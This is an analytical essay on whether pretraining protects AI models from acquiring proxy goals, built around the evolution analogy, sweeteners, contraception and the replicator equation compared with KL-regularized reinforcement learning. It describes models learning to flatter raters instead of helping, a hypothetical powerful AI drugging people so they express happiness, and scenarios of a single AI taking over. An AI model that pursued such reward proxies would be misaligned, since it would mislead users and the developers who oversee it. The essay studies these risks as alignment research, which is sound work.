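# Does a pretrained starting point protect against proxy goals? The argument from evolution's inherited machinery

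## The argument and the ideas it uses

The evolution analogy is an argument about whether training gives an artificial intelligence (AI) the goals its developers want it to have. Natural selection favored whatever variants left the most descendants, yet few people try to leave as many descendants as they can. They want food, sex, company and many other things, some of which now do little for reproduction or even hinder it. Pessimists about AI take this as a warning that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Some optimists answer that AI developers start from a better place. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and only then reward it for good behavior, so the rewards act on human-like tendencies the model already has. These optimists say that evolution, by contrast, had to produce animals' goals from nothing. Pessimists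 reply that evolution worked on animals that already had nervous systems, and that their descendants still came to crave sweetness rather than reproductive success.

### Selection and training

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, restates the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to inherit what made the difference. For example, many ancestors of today's squirrels starved in winter before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts starved less often, so the instinct spread. This could happen without any squirrel knowing that winter was coming or that buried nuts would be food later.

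Fitness is a variant's expected reproductive success. Survival counts only so far as it leads to offspring. A squirrel that lives ten years without breeding passes on fewer genes than one that dies after three and leaves five healthy young. Fitness is defined by expected rather than actual success because luck affects what happens to individuals, and a falling branch can kill even the best-equipped squirrel. Inclusive fitness also counts a variant's effect on relatives who share the genes. A childless aunt may add to her inclusive fitness by helping her sister bring up three children.

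Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Such a model assigns probabilities to text. It predicts the next chunk of a word from the chunks before it, and produces a whole passage by repeating this prediction (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, start out random, and each training step adjusts them slightly to improve its predictions. Given the words "preheat the oven to", a trained model puts most of its probability on a temperature and almost none on "Tuesday". To continue a quarrel on a web forum, a model has to track what the people in it believe and want, so pretraining can teach a model more than grammar and facts.

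Reinforcement learning usually comes later. It makes outputs more or less likely according to a numerical score, called the reward. As Lockwood describes it, the model answers a question several times, something scores the answers, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a customer writes in about a lost parcel and the model drafts four replies. If raters give the highest score to the reply that apologizes and explains how to get a refund, the model becomes more likely to answer other customers that way. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and reinforcement learning is a large part of it.

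Fitness in evolution and reward in training are both selection criteria, the quantities that determine which variants or outputs are kept. But a developer also has an intended goal, which the reward may capture badly. In the parcel example, the raters might reward a warm tone and miss a wrong refund address. Evolution has no intended goal, so people who call humans one of evolution's "failures" can only be comparing what humans want with the selection criterion.

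### The original analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known recent version of the analogy in chapter 4 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central example is sugar. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favored people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, rather than giving them a desire for calories as such. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

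Contraception is an older example of the same thing. In a passage from *The Moral Animal* that Econlib (2010) quotes, Robert Wright says that selection got people to reproduce by making them love sex, without giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children, and that this worked until contraceptives appeared.

A drive is a motivation that makes an animal or a model seek something for its own sake. In both cases, what the drive made animals seek was correlated with reproductive success while selection was at work, so the difference between the two mattered little. In a new environment, that correlation broke down. Such a drive is called a proxy drive, and the breakdown is called decoupling.

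AI developers cannot directly give a model the wish to help people, so they reward outward signs of help, such as a person's approval. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what helps" and "do what makes people say it helped" can fit the training data equally well. They take the flattery of current chatbots as an early sign that models learn the second. This flattery is mostly a nuisance, though they note that it can be dangerous for a user on the edge of psychosis. They worry more about a similar drive in a system with far more power over its surroundings, which might drug people to make them express happiness. Training might instead leave such a system with a stranger preference, as far from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar.

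They also say in the same supplement that squirrel-like instincts are only one way for things to go wrong, and that any method of growing a very intelligent system is likely to run into complications, even a method with no direct counterpart in biology. So an objection that defeats the analogy would not by itself refute the book.

### The optimist's answer

Critics have objected to the comparison with evolution on several grounds. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and change course. This objection concerns supervision, so it would hold whatever state the model was in when reward training began.

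An earlier argument came close to the answer at issue here, which concerns the starting point. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, mainly disputed a prediction that AI abilities would jump suddenly, but also held that humans' indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence about AI. Pope pointed out that an animal's brain learns from scratch over a lifetime, and that this learning is lost when the animal dies. At two updates a second for twenty years, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection takes one small step. Pope argued that no sensible developer would train an AI that way.

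An individual learns from scratch, but it inherits a genome that already contains the plan of a working nervous system. Anyone who says that evolution started from nothing has to specify whether they mean the individual's learning or the genome, and much of the later dispute depends on this distinction.

The more recent version relies on what pretraining puts into a model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei writes that models inherit a vast range of human-like motivations from pretraining, and that post-training is thought to select among these more than it focuses the model on a new goal. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A month later, three Anthropic researchers set out the idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They say that a pretrained model can simulate many characters, or personas, and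 that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes post-training as promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones.

On this view, reinforcement learning mostly reweights dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain situations. It changes how common or strong existing dispositions are, and seldom installs a disposition or drive that was absent at the start. If that is right, the optimist has a reason to expect fewer proxies. Early mammals had no desire for descendants that selection could strengthen, so selection strengthened or built something cruder. A pretrained model already contains honest and helpful characters when a developer starts rewarding honest, helpful replies. Making those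 characters more prominent is an easy way to raise the score, and training tends to favor easy ways of doing that.

Marks and colleagues support this last point with an example from evolution. The forelimb bones of vertebrates all derive from one ancestral structure, which selection adapted to different uses instead of producing new limbs from scratch. They suggest that training reuses personas in the same way. The comparison conflicts with the view that evolution built everything from nothing, but an optimist does not need that view. An optimist can grant that evolution also reused old parts and argue that the parts pretraining supplies are better suited to the purpose.

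These people claim that if a pretrained model's motives go wrong, the result should look like a recognizable human failing, such as ambition or resentment, rather than an alien craving. None of them claims that a pretrained start makes a model safe. The characters a model learns in pretraining include villains, and Amodei worries that science fiction about rebellious machines could shape how a model behaves. He rejects the view that misaligned AI is inevitable, but considers it a real risk. Marks and colleagues say it is poorly understood how far post-training only draws out what was already there, and they expect that much more of it could weaken the case.

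In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, an entry in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human ideas. They answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare using human data to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, with the typos corrected, which improves the odds astronomically but leaves them hopeless. Their reply depends on the target being narrow, because an AI would have to care about the right things in exactly the right way. A pessimist can also argue from biology, without assuming anything about the size of the target.

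### The pessimist's reply in four steps

1. Natural selection, like reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, modified machinery that was already there. Ancestral animals had nervous systems, with innate reward circuits that marked some experiences as good and others as bad.
2. It still produced proxy drives, such as the taste for sweetness and the sex drive.
3. The cause was therefore something other than the lack of a starting point, and AI training shares that cause.
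4. So a pretrained start does not by itself protect a model from acquiring proxy drives.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement contains some of the ideas used in the four-step argument, but not the argument itself. They write that it was easier for genes to link taste buds to "an existing reward system" than to link the same rewards to a complex idea like nutrition, which is a specific case of the first step. They also suggest a possible cause for the third step: human ancestors had to eat before they were clever enough to understand why.

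The argument depends mostly on its third step, which makes two claims. The first is about the past. If proxies appeared even though inherited machinery was present, the lack of any starting point cannot explain them, though the lack of a suitable one still might. No early mammal had a concept of reproductive success for selection to attach a reward to, whereas a pretrained model does have some concept of helping a person. An optimist can base the whole disagreement on this difference. The second claim is about AI, and even a perfect account of the sweet tooth would not establish it. The cause of proxies may be missing from language models if they arose because early animals could not represent what was being selected for, but it may well be present if they arose because a simpler signal earned the same score as the real thing.

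"Does not by itself protect" can also mean two things. The weak reading is that a model with a pretrained start can still end up with proxy drives. The strong reading is that a pretrained start gives no protection at all, so proxy drives are as likely and as serious with it as without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reward training gave a proxy drive to nine in ten models that started from random weights and to one in ten that started from pretraining. The weak conclusion would be true and the strong one badly false. A single clear case of a proxy drive in a pretrained model is enough to establish the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion requires a comparison between starting points, which the history of life does not obviously supply, because every animal that evolved a sweet tooth started with machinery inherited from its ancestors.

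"What makes a drive a proxy" covers the second step first and examines whether the drives for sweetness and sex are proxies. "Reweighting existing dispositions and installing new ones" then makes the optimist's distinction exact enough to test. "How natural selection built drives from inherited neural machinery" covers the first step, which is a matter of biology. For the historical half of the third step, "Why inherited machinery still yielded proxies" compares the possible causes, and "Selective breeding as a test" looks at animals whose breeders, unlike evolution, had an intended goal. Whether AI training shares the cause depends partly on what the model brings with it, which "What a pretrained language model starts with" describes. "Proxy goals after reward training on pretrained models" tests the fourth step directly, and "What the argument establishes" addresses the choice between the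 weak and the strong conclusion.

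## What makes a drive a proxy

Both sides of the argument describe the taste for sweetness and the sex drive as proxies for reproductive success, usually without defining "proxy". A useful definition must be exact enough that a drive could fail to meet it.

### The definition

Let *c* be the amount of some cue that an animal obtains, such as sweet food. Let *w* be the number of offspring it leaves, a rough measure of fitness. A drive toward *c* is a proxy drive for fitness if it meets three conditions:

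1. The animal seeks *c* for its own sake.
2. In the environment where selection shaped the drive, animals that obtained more *c* tended to leave more offspring. In symbols, Cov(*c*, *w*) > 0.
3. *c* and *w* are different things, so an animal can in principle get more of one without getting more of the other.

Decoupling happens when a new environment shrinks this covariance, or makes it negative, while animals go on seeking *c*.

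Two quantities have a positive covariance when they tend to be high together and low together. Suppose four people eat one, two, three and four portions of sweet food a day. The table gives invented figures for the number of children each raises in three environments.

| Portions a day | Food is scarce and sweet food is rich in energy | Sweet food contains no energy | Food is plentiful and extra sugar causes illness |
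|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Covariance** | **0.75** | **0** | **−0.75** |

When food is scarce, the person who eats four portions is 1.5 portions and one child above average, which contributes 1.5 to the total. The person who eats one portion is below average by the same amounts, which contributes another 1.5. The other two contribute nothing, and dividing the total by four people gives 0.75. Each person's liking for sweet food is the same in both columns, and only the food's effect on them differs. A drive can therefore be a proxy for thousands of generations before it stops being associated with having more children.

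Selection strengthens a drive only if inheriting a stronger version of it leads to more offspring, so a covariance alone does not explain how a drive evolved. For example, healthy people might find more fruit and also raise more children, even if the fruit did nothing for them.

### Motives and evolutionary explanations

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began migrating on the night of August 25. One answer is that the days had grown shorter and cold air had arrived. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter. Mayr called the daylight and the cold proximate causes, and the winter shortage of insects an ultimate cause. Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen divided questions about behavior further, into how a behavior works, how it develops during life, what it is good for and how it evolved.

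Anyone who calls a drive a proxy is making a claim about both the immediate and the evolutionary causes of behavior. Someone takes a second slice of cake because it tastes good, and it tastes good because ancestors who liked sweet things had more offspring. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides warned against treating the evolutionary explanation as a secret motive, as when people say that parents love their children only in order to spread their genes. In their terms, organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. For example, a couple using a condom is still acting on the sex drive that led their ancestors to have children.

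### Sweet taste

Sweetness mattered to fitness because sweet food contained energy, and energy helped people survive and reproduce. Either link can break.

Low-calorie sweeteners taste sweet but provide little or no energy. In *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions*, participants found a sucralose drink as sweet and as pleasant as a glucose drink, and both more pleasant than water. But in *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, young adults' blood glucose and insulin rose after a drink with 25 grams of sugar and not after the low-calorie drinks. Their appetite changed about equally after all the drinks.

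If people later ate enough to replace the missing energy, the link would hold in the long run. Trials disagree about how much of it they replace. According to *Metabolic Effects of Selected Conventional and Alternative Sweeteners*, Gadah and colleagues found that people ate less after a sugary drink than after one with sucralose, but took in more energy in total when the drink was counted. Chern and colleagues found that people made up the whole difference by the end of the day. In *Sucrose reduction with maintained sweetness level lowers glycemic fluctuations and energy intake*, 32 healthy adults took in less energy when researchers cut the sugar in a drink but kept it equally sweet.

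The World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed trials of sweeteners and body weight for *Use of non-sugar sweeteners* (2023). People given sweeteners weighed less than people given sugar, but no less than people given water or nothing. This is expected if sweeteners supply the taste without the energy and people make up only part of the missing energy. Most of these trials lasted three months or less, and WHO found no evidence of a long-term benefit. Studies that followed people's own habits for years linked sweeteners with higher weight, but people who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks, so those studies cannot establish which came first.

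*Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews three more recent groups of trials. One author works for the food company Cargill. In one trial, people who had lost weight on a diet either used or avoided sweeteners for a year. The users kept off 7.2 kilograms on average and the avoiders 5.6.

Another trial in the same review is more informative about the drive itself. For six months, three groups of adults got 10–15, 25–30 or 40–45 percent of their energy from sweet foods made with both sugar and sweeteners. Liking for sweetness did not change in any group, even though sweetness was a poor guide to energy.

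Sugar itself is a better example of a reversal than sucralose, because someone with plenty to eat who chooses a diet cola loses nothing her body needs. Americans' intake of sugary drinks rose by 135 percent between 1977 and 2001 and remains high despite a later decline, according to *Effects of Short-Term (14-Day) Intake of Sucrose and Non-Caloric Sweeteners*. Studies consistently associate these drinks with weight gain and type 2 diabetes. The sweet taste still comes with energy, but for many people more energy has become harmful.

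The evidence establishes that sweetness no longer reliably tracks energy or, in heavy consumers of sugar, health. It is reasonable to infer that it no longer reliably tracks reproductive success either, but none of these studies measured how many children people had. Diabetes and heart disease often develop after people have finished having children, so damage to health need not mean an equal loss of fitness.

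### The sex drive

Contraception is a clearer example because fewer steps separate sex from reproduction. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) reports that 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49, or 46 percent, used modern contraception in 2021. UN News' *Around 224 million women still don't access family planning* (2025) reports that the number of users worldwide has doubled since 1990. Most of them presumably still want sex, and they are trying to prevent it from producing children.

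Fertility has also fallen, from 5 children per woman in the 1960s to 2.2 in 2024, according to Università Cattolica's (2025) summary of a United Nations report. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size without migration. By August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick judged that humanity was probably below this replacement rate for the first time (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026).

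These averages are weaker evidence of decoupling than they look. If people had half as much sex and therefore half as many children, fertility would fall even though sex was as likely as before to produce children. Contraceptive use is more direct evidence, because it shows people obtaining the cue (sex) while preventing the result (children). A fall from five births to two also exaggerates the loss of fitness, because fitness depends on surviving descendants and many children in earlier centuries died young.

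The link has not disappeared either. Focus 2030's *The access to contraception around the world* counts 74 million unintended pregnancies a year in low- and middle-income countries. The covariance in the definition has shrunk a great deal but is still positive.

People had sex without raising children long before modern contraceptives. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), notes that devices resembling condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and parents in some foraging societies have abandoned newborns they could not carry or feed. A desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, since someone also had to look after the child for years. Selection shaped several desires that affect reproduction, and some are much closer to fitness than lust is.

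### Parental love and the wish for children

Parental love is a harder case. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the obvious objection to the evolution analogy that people care about children, which seems pretty close to caring about fitness. Its author would gladly be replaced by something that used their atoms to serve their own values, but not by something that used those atoms to maximize inclusive fitness.

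Parental love is still a proxy by this definition. A parent wants the child to be well, and the child's welfare is not the same as the number of the parent's descendants. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. Some couples stop at two children so that they can do more for each, and their love for those children is then a reason not to have more. But a neglected infant dies in any environment, so parental love has continued to track fitness far more closely than the taste for sweetness has.

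The wish to have children is closer still. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports on a United Nations survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries. Most wanted two or three children, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted. Some low fertility comes from obstacles, so it does not show that people have stopped wanting descendants.

Even so, people who want children usually want only two or three, and they want to raise them. Sperm donation is a useful test because it lets a man have many genetic children with little effort and without raising them, and hardly any men are interested. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre makes this point in a dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell answers that some men go to great lengths to donate, and that a few have committed felonies to do it. TekhneMakre agrees that those men probably do want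 something like fitness, but considers them very rare.

A wish for grandchildren would track fitness better than a wish for children, since a child who never reproduces does little to continue the line. Many older people want grandchildren, though the wish is seldom as strong as hunger or lust. "Why inherited machinery still yielded proxies" considers why no stronger version evolved.

Proxies therefore differ in how many ordinary situations separate *c* from *w*. Calling them all proxies is correct but hides a large difference between a craving that a packet of sucralose can satisfy and a love that keeps children alive. Judging drives one at a time can also mislead. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) treat each human goal as a different proxy for fitness and argue that the goals approximate it better in balance than when a person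 pursues one to excess, as in addiction.

### Two gaps

The same definition works for AI if *w* stands for the reward. The drive a model learns may then differ from the reward used in training. But a developer also has an intended goal, so there is a second possible mismatch, between the reward and what the developer wanted.

In the parcel example, the raters reward a warm tone and miss a wrong refund address, so the criterion differs from the intended goal, whatever the model learns. Suppose instead that the raters score every reply correctly, but every good reply in training happens to contain an apology. If the model came to value apologizing for its own sake, its drive would differ from the criterion.

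Evolution can provide evidence only about the gap between drive and criterion, because nobody designed its criterion with a different goal in mind. Debaters often confuse this gap with the one between the criterion and what its designers intended. If raters prefer to be flattered, for instance, a model that flatters them is doing what the reward favors. The fault lies in the reward, so the human taste for sugar is not a precedent for it.

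TekhneMakre arrived at a similar distinction during the dialogue with Cannell. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing and it pursues another, and "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it tramples on its maker's goals. TekhneMakre first argued that humans are misaligned with evolution, then dropped that wording because evolution is not an agent and has no goals, but kept the claim that humans pursue something other than what evolution selected them for. Values-misalignment is any mismatch between the maker's goals and the agent's, so either gap can cause it.

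The gaps can also cancel out. If raters reward warm replies that give wrong addresses, the developer is better off with a model that still cares about getting the address right. Cannell, in a comment under the 2023 post, welcomes some decoupling in humans for a comparable reason, since without it life would consist of multiplying forever. To conclude that a model's drive is bad because it differs from the reward, a pessimist therefore also needs the premise that drives which depart from the reward seldom move toward what the developer intended. The optimist's claim about pretraining amounts to denying that premise, because a model that starts with many honest and helpful characters can depart from the reward toward one of those.

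### Whether fitness is what evolution selects for

Some critics of the analogy object that fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait and is not itself the thing selected. Their example is a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for pale wings and 80 copies of a gene for dark ones. All the pale moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones are allowed to breed, and each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies. The next generation receives 5,400 copies of the pale gene, or 45 for each old copy, and 2,600 copies of the dark gene, or 32.5 for each old copy. These per-copy figures are the genes' fitness, yet it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for pale wings.

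The arithmetic is the same when birds select among moths, and the favored color can change. Soot in English cities gave dark moths the advantage, and pale moths regained it when the air became cleaner. On this view, selection favored people who wanted sex, wanted children and cared for them, and nothing has gone wrong because people still want all of these things.

The definition of a proxy drive still holds under this objection because it does not assume that evolution has a target. It requires only that people who obtained more of the cue tended to leave more offspring, and that this relation can change. The moths do not really support the critics either. A breeder can choose a color on a whim, and reproductive success then follows from the choice, but in the wild, survival and reproduction determine which color spreads. This explains both the dark moths and the pale ones.

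We also risk making the match true by definition. One reply under Cannell's post points out that if we define a search's target as whatever it produced, no search could ever produce the wrong thing.

The objection does correct an exaggeration, though. Humans kept their old desires as they became clever and their circumstances changed, and a forager from 20,000 years ago would recognize most of them. Human history therefore gives a good deal of support to the expectation that old drives will have new consequences, but little to the expectation that a trained AI will suddenly turn to goals unrelated to anything in its training.

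### Whether eight billion people count as a success

Cannell accepts fitness as the measure and argues that humans, whose brains pursued proxies for thousands of years, score extremely well on it. He estimates that there are more than ten thousand times as many of us as one would expect of a typical great ape. Most individuals fall short of their possible fitness, but that is true of many species, and selection depends on it. Failure would mean a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that were common, Cannell argues, we would expect to find traces of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct, or the ruined cities of early relatives of the elephant.

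TekhneMakre replies that selection mostly favors genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10 percent more offspring than everyone else, but once the whole population carries it, it cuts everyone's offspring by 20 percent. The gene spreads at every stage because carriers always do better than their neighbors. If the population was stable to begin with, once everyone carries the gene each generation is 0.88 times the size of the one before (1.1 × 0.8). Judged by headcount, this would be a disaster, even though selection worked as it normally does. Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, which limits such genes, and that humans have done well on any reasonable measure.

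A headcount also lags behind behavior, so today's population of eight billion partly reflects what people did before contraception was widespread. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* attributes most future population growth to large generations born when birth rates were higher, who are now reaching childbearing age. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056.

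Some of Cannell's commenters expect natural selection to correct the decline, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of humanity. They may be right over enough generations, but for now the decline is spreading faster than selection can correct it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick report in their abstract that 219 of 236 countries have their own downward trend, that none of these trends is leveling off, and that the fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women.

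Even if Cannell is right about how well humans score on fitness, their drives are still proxies. A drive can produce very good results while it stays coupled to the criterion, and the pessimist's second step is only that natural selection produced proxy drives. Cannell's argument matters more for how much harm a proxy does. It supports the optimist on that question, because an imperfect set of drives served human fitness well as humans invented farming, cities and medicine.

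It is less clear how far that comfort extends to AI. A commenter on the dialogue asked whether Cannell would call it a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare only as much as a random person cares about having as many descendants as possible. In the dialogue, Cannell attributes much of evolution's success to large populations, in which one individual's odd desires make little difference. He thinks it unlikely that a single AI will suddenly take over the world, but says that if one did, the comparison with a whole species would no longer hold, and it would be as if one medieval person had seized the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that that person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and says that for AI those odds would mean a high risk of doom.

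## Reweighting existing dispositions and installing new ones

The optimist argues that reinforcement learning reweights dispositions that pretraining supplied, whereas evolution had to install drives that no ancestor had. Reweighting has an exact mathematical form in biology and a nearly identical one in machine learning. Reweighting alone is compatible with either side's conclusion.

### The two formulas

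When selection acts without mutation, each variant's share of the population changes like this:

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *w*(*x*) / mean *w*

Here *p*(*x*) is variant *x*'s share of the population in one generation, and *p*′(*x*) is its share in the next. The variant's fitness is *w*(*x*), and mean *w* is the population's average fitness. A variant whose fitness is 10 percent above average becomes 10 percent more common. Biologists call this rule the replicator equation. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) gives a general version in which a variant's fitness can depend on the rest of the population, as when cheats prosper only while most others are honest.

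Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without one, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best strategy is to produce nothing but the highest-scoring output. With the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *y* is an output, such as a reply to the customer with the lost parcel. The starting model gives that reply the probability π₀(*y*), and the ideal trained model gives it π\*(*y*). The reply's reward is *r*(*y*), and β sets the weight of the penalty. The function exp raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power in brackets, so a higher reward means a larger factor. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Fan (2026) derives the formula in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* and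 cautions that the algorithms developers use only approximate it.

Suppose the starting model apologizes but gives the wrong refund details in 10 percent of its replies, which earn a reward of 1. In another 1 percent it gives the right details, which earns 2. The wrong replies initially outnumber the right ones 10 to 1. If β is 1, training multiplies the wrong replies by 2.72 and the right ones by 7.39, which reduces the ratio to 3.7 to 1. If β is 0.25, the right replies end up outnumbering the wrong ones 5.5 to 1. Cutting β to a quarter has the same effect as applying the original factors four times, so a weaker penalty works like more generations of selection.

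Both formulas multiply a starting share by a factor for success and then rescale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, does the same. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, and then rescales. Harper matches the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. Korbak and colleagues do something similar for training, with the pretrained model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

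The resemblance does not establish much by itself, because many processes share it. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection, Bayesian updating and most common training algorithms with a single equation. Processes that share such a general form can still differ in whether they produce proxy drives. The shares also refer to different things. If 20 percent of the animals in a population seek sweetness, the share counts the animals that have that drive. If a single model gives some kind of reply 20 percent of the time, the formula describes how often it gives that reply to one prompt, not what drives it has.

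Under these formulas, a disposition that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. If no animal in a population wants descendants as such, selection alone will never produce one that does, however many young such an animal would leave. Likewise, reweighting cannot produce a reply that the starting model could never have written.

Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect as zero. The model learns only from replies it produces during training. If a good reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and the developer samples 800 replies, there is a 45 percent chance that it never appears and so is never rewarded. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) found in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that training on mathematics problems can gradually suppress ways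 of reasoning that earn just as much reward as the ones it keeps. Once a way of reasoning has become too rare in the samples, training seldom recovers it. Small populations can lose rare variants in a similar way. If 0.1 percent of a population of 1,000 carries a variant, only one animal has it, and a falling branch can eliminate the variant in the first generation.

### A worked example

A hypothetical population has three kinds of animal. Cue-seekers want something that usually goes along with reproductive success, such as sweet food. They start at 20 percent of the population and have a fitness of 1.10. Criterion-seekers want reproductive success itself. They start at 0.1 percent and have a slightly higher fitness of 1.11, because they ignore the cue on the rare occasions when it misleads. The other 79.9 percent want neither and have a fitness of 1.00.

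Mean fitness in the first round is 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.001 × 1.11 + 0.799 × 1.00, or about 1.020. The cue-seekers' share therefore rises from 20 percent to 0.2 × 1.10 / 1.020, or about 21.6 percent. The table extends this calculation to many rounds, first with these starting shares and then with the shares of cue-seekers and criterion-seekers swapped. Animals of the third kind make up the rest.

| Round | Cue-seekers (%) | Criterion-seekers (%) | Cue-seekers, shares swapped (%) | Criterion-seekers, shares swapped (%) |
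|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 15 | 51.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 63 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 99.2 |
| 300 | 93.0 | 7.0 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 |
| 585 | 50.1 | 49.9 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 97.7 | under 0.1 | over 99.9 |

With the original shares, cue-seekers outnumber the third kind by 99 to 1 after about 63 rounds. Criterion-seekers have the highest fitness throughout, but they start out 200 times rarer than cue-seekers, and the ratio of criterion-seekers to cue-seekers grows by only 0.9 percent a round. They need about 585 rounds to catch up, because (1.11/1.10)⁵⁸⁵ is roughly 200. At 25 years to a human generation, that is more than 14,000 years, longer than people have farmed. The environment would probably have changed by then, and the fitness figures with it.

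With the shares swapped, criterion-seekers outnumber cue-seekers in every round and overtake the third kind within 14 rounds. The variants, their fitness and the selection rule are unchanged, and no mutation occurs in either case. Pure reweighting can therefore produce a population of proxy-driven animals or one that wants exactly what selection favors, depending on the starting shares.

How quickly criterion-seekers catch up also depends on the gap in fitness. Starting from 0.1 percent, they would take about 61 rounds if their fitness were 1.20. If the cue never misled anyone, both kinds would have a fitness of 1.10 and criterion-seekers would never catch up. So a rare disposition to pursue the criterion itself has little chance of catching up when a common proxy does almost as well.

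In AI training, the same numbers can favor the developer. A disposition to seek the criterion is then a disposition to seek reward, which serves the developer only if the reward matches the intended goal. Suppose raters overlook some wrong refund addresses. A disposition to help the customer might then have a success factor of 1.10, and a disposition to please the raters by any means 1.11. If pretraining puts the helpful disposition at 20 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, and the developer stops training after 63 rounds, the model will nearly always be trying to help.

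This calculation expresses the optimist's hope, but its result depends on the starting shares, which the claim that training mostly reweights existing dispositions does not determine. A pessimist could accept that claim and put flattery's starting share at 20 percent instead. Researchers can test such disagreements by varying a model's starting point, as "What a pretrained language model starts with" describes.

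### Where new variants come from

Real evolution is not pure reweighting, because offspring can differ from their parents. To include mutation, let *Q*(*j*, *k*) be the fraction of variant *j*'s offspring that belong to variant *k*. The share of variant *k* in the next generation is then:

*p*′(*k*) = [sum over all *j* of *p*(*j*) × *w*(*j*) × *Q*(*j*, *k*)] / mean *w*

A variant can now rise from zero. If a population has no criterion-seekers, and one in 100,000 of the cue-seekers' young is born a criterion-seeker, then criterion-seekers make up about two in a million after one generation. Selection can then multiply that share.

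Iacovacci (2026) proves in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that, if each variant's fitness stays constant, the change in a population's average fitness splits exactly into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation. The selection part equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. It falls to zero when all individuals are equally fit, so only mutation can then change the average. Iacovacci notes that the match with Bayes' rule breaks down once mutation is included, which makes sense because a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it.

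Sexual reproduction adds recombination, which combines genes from two parents in one offspring. If one gene is useful only alongside another, and the two are found in different families, that benefit can't help either gene spread until a child inherits both. Recombination creates no new genes in this case, but it can produce an animal unlike any before it.

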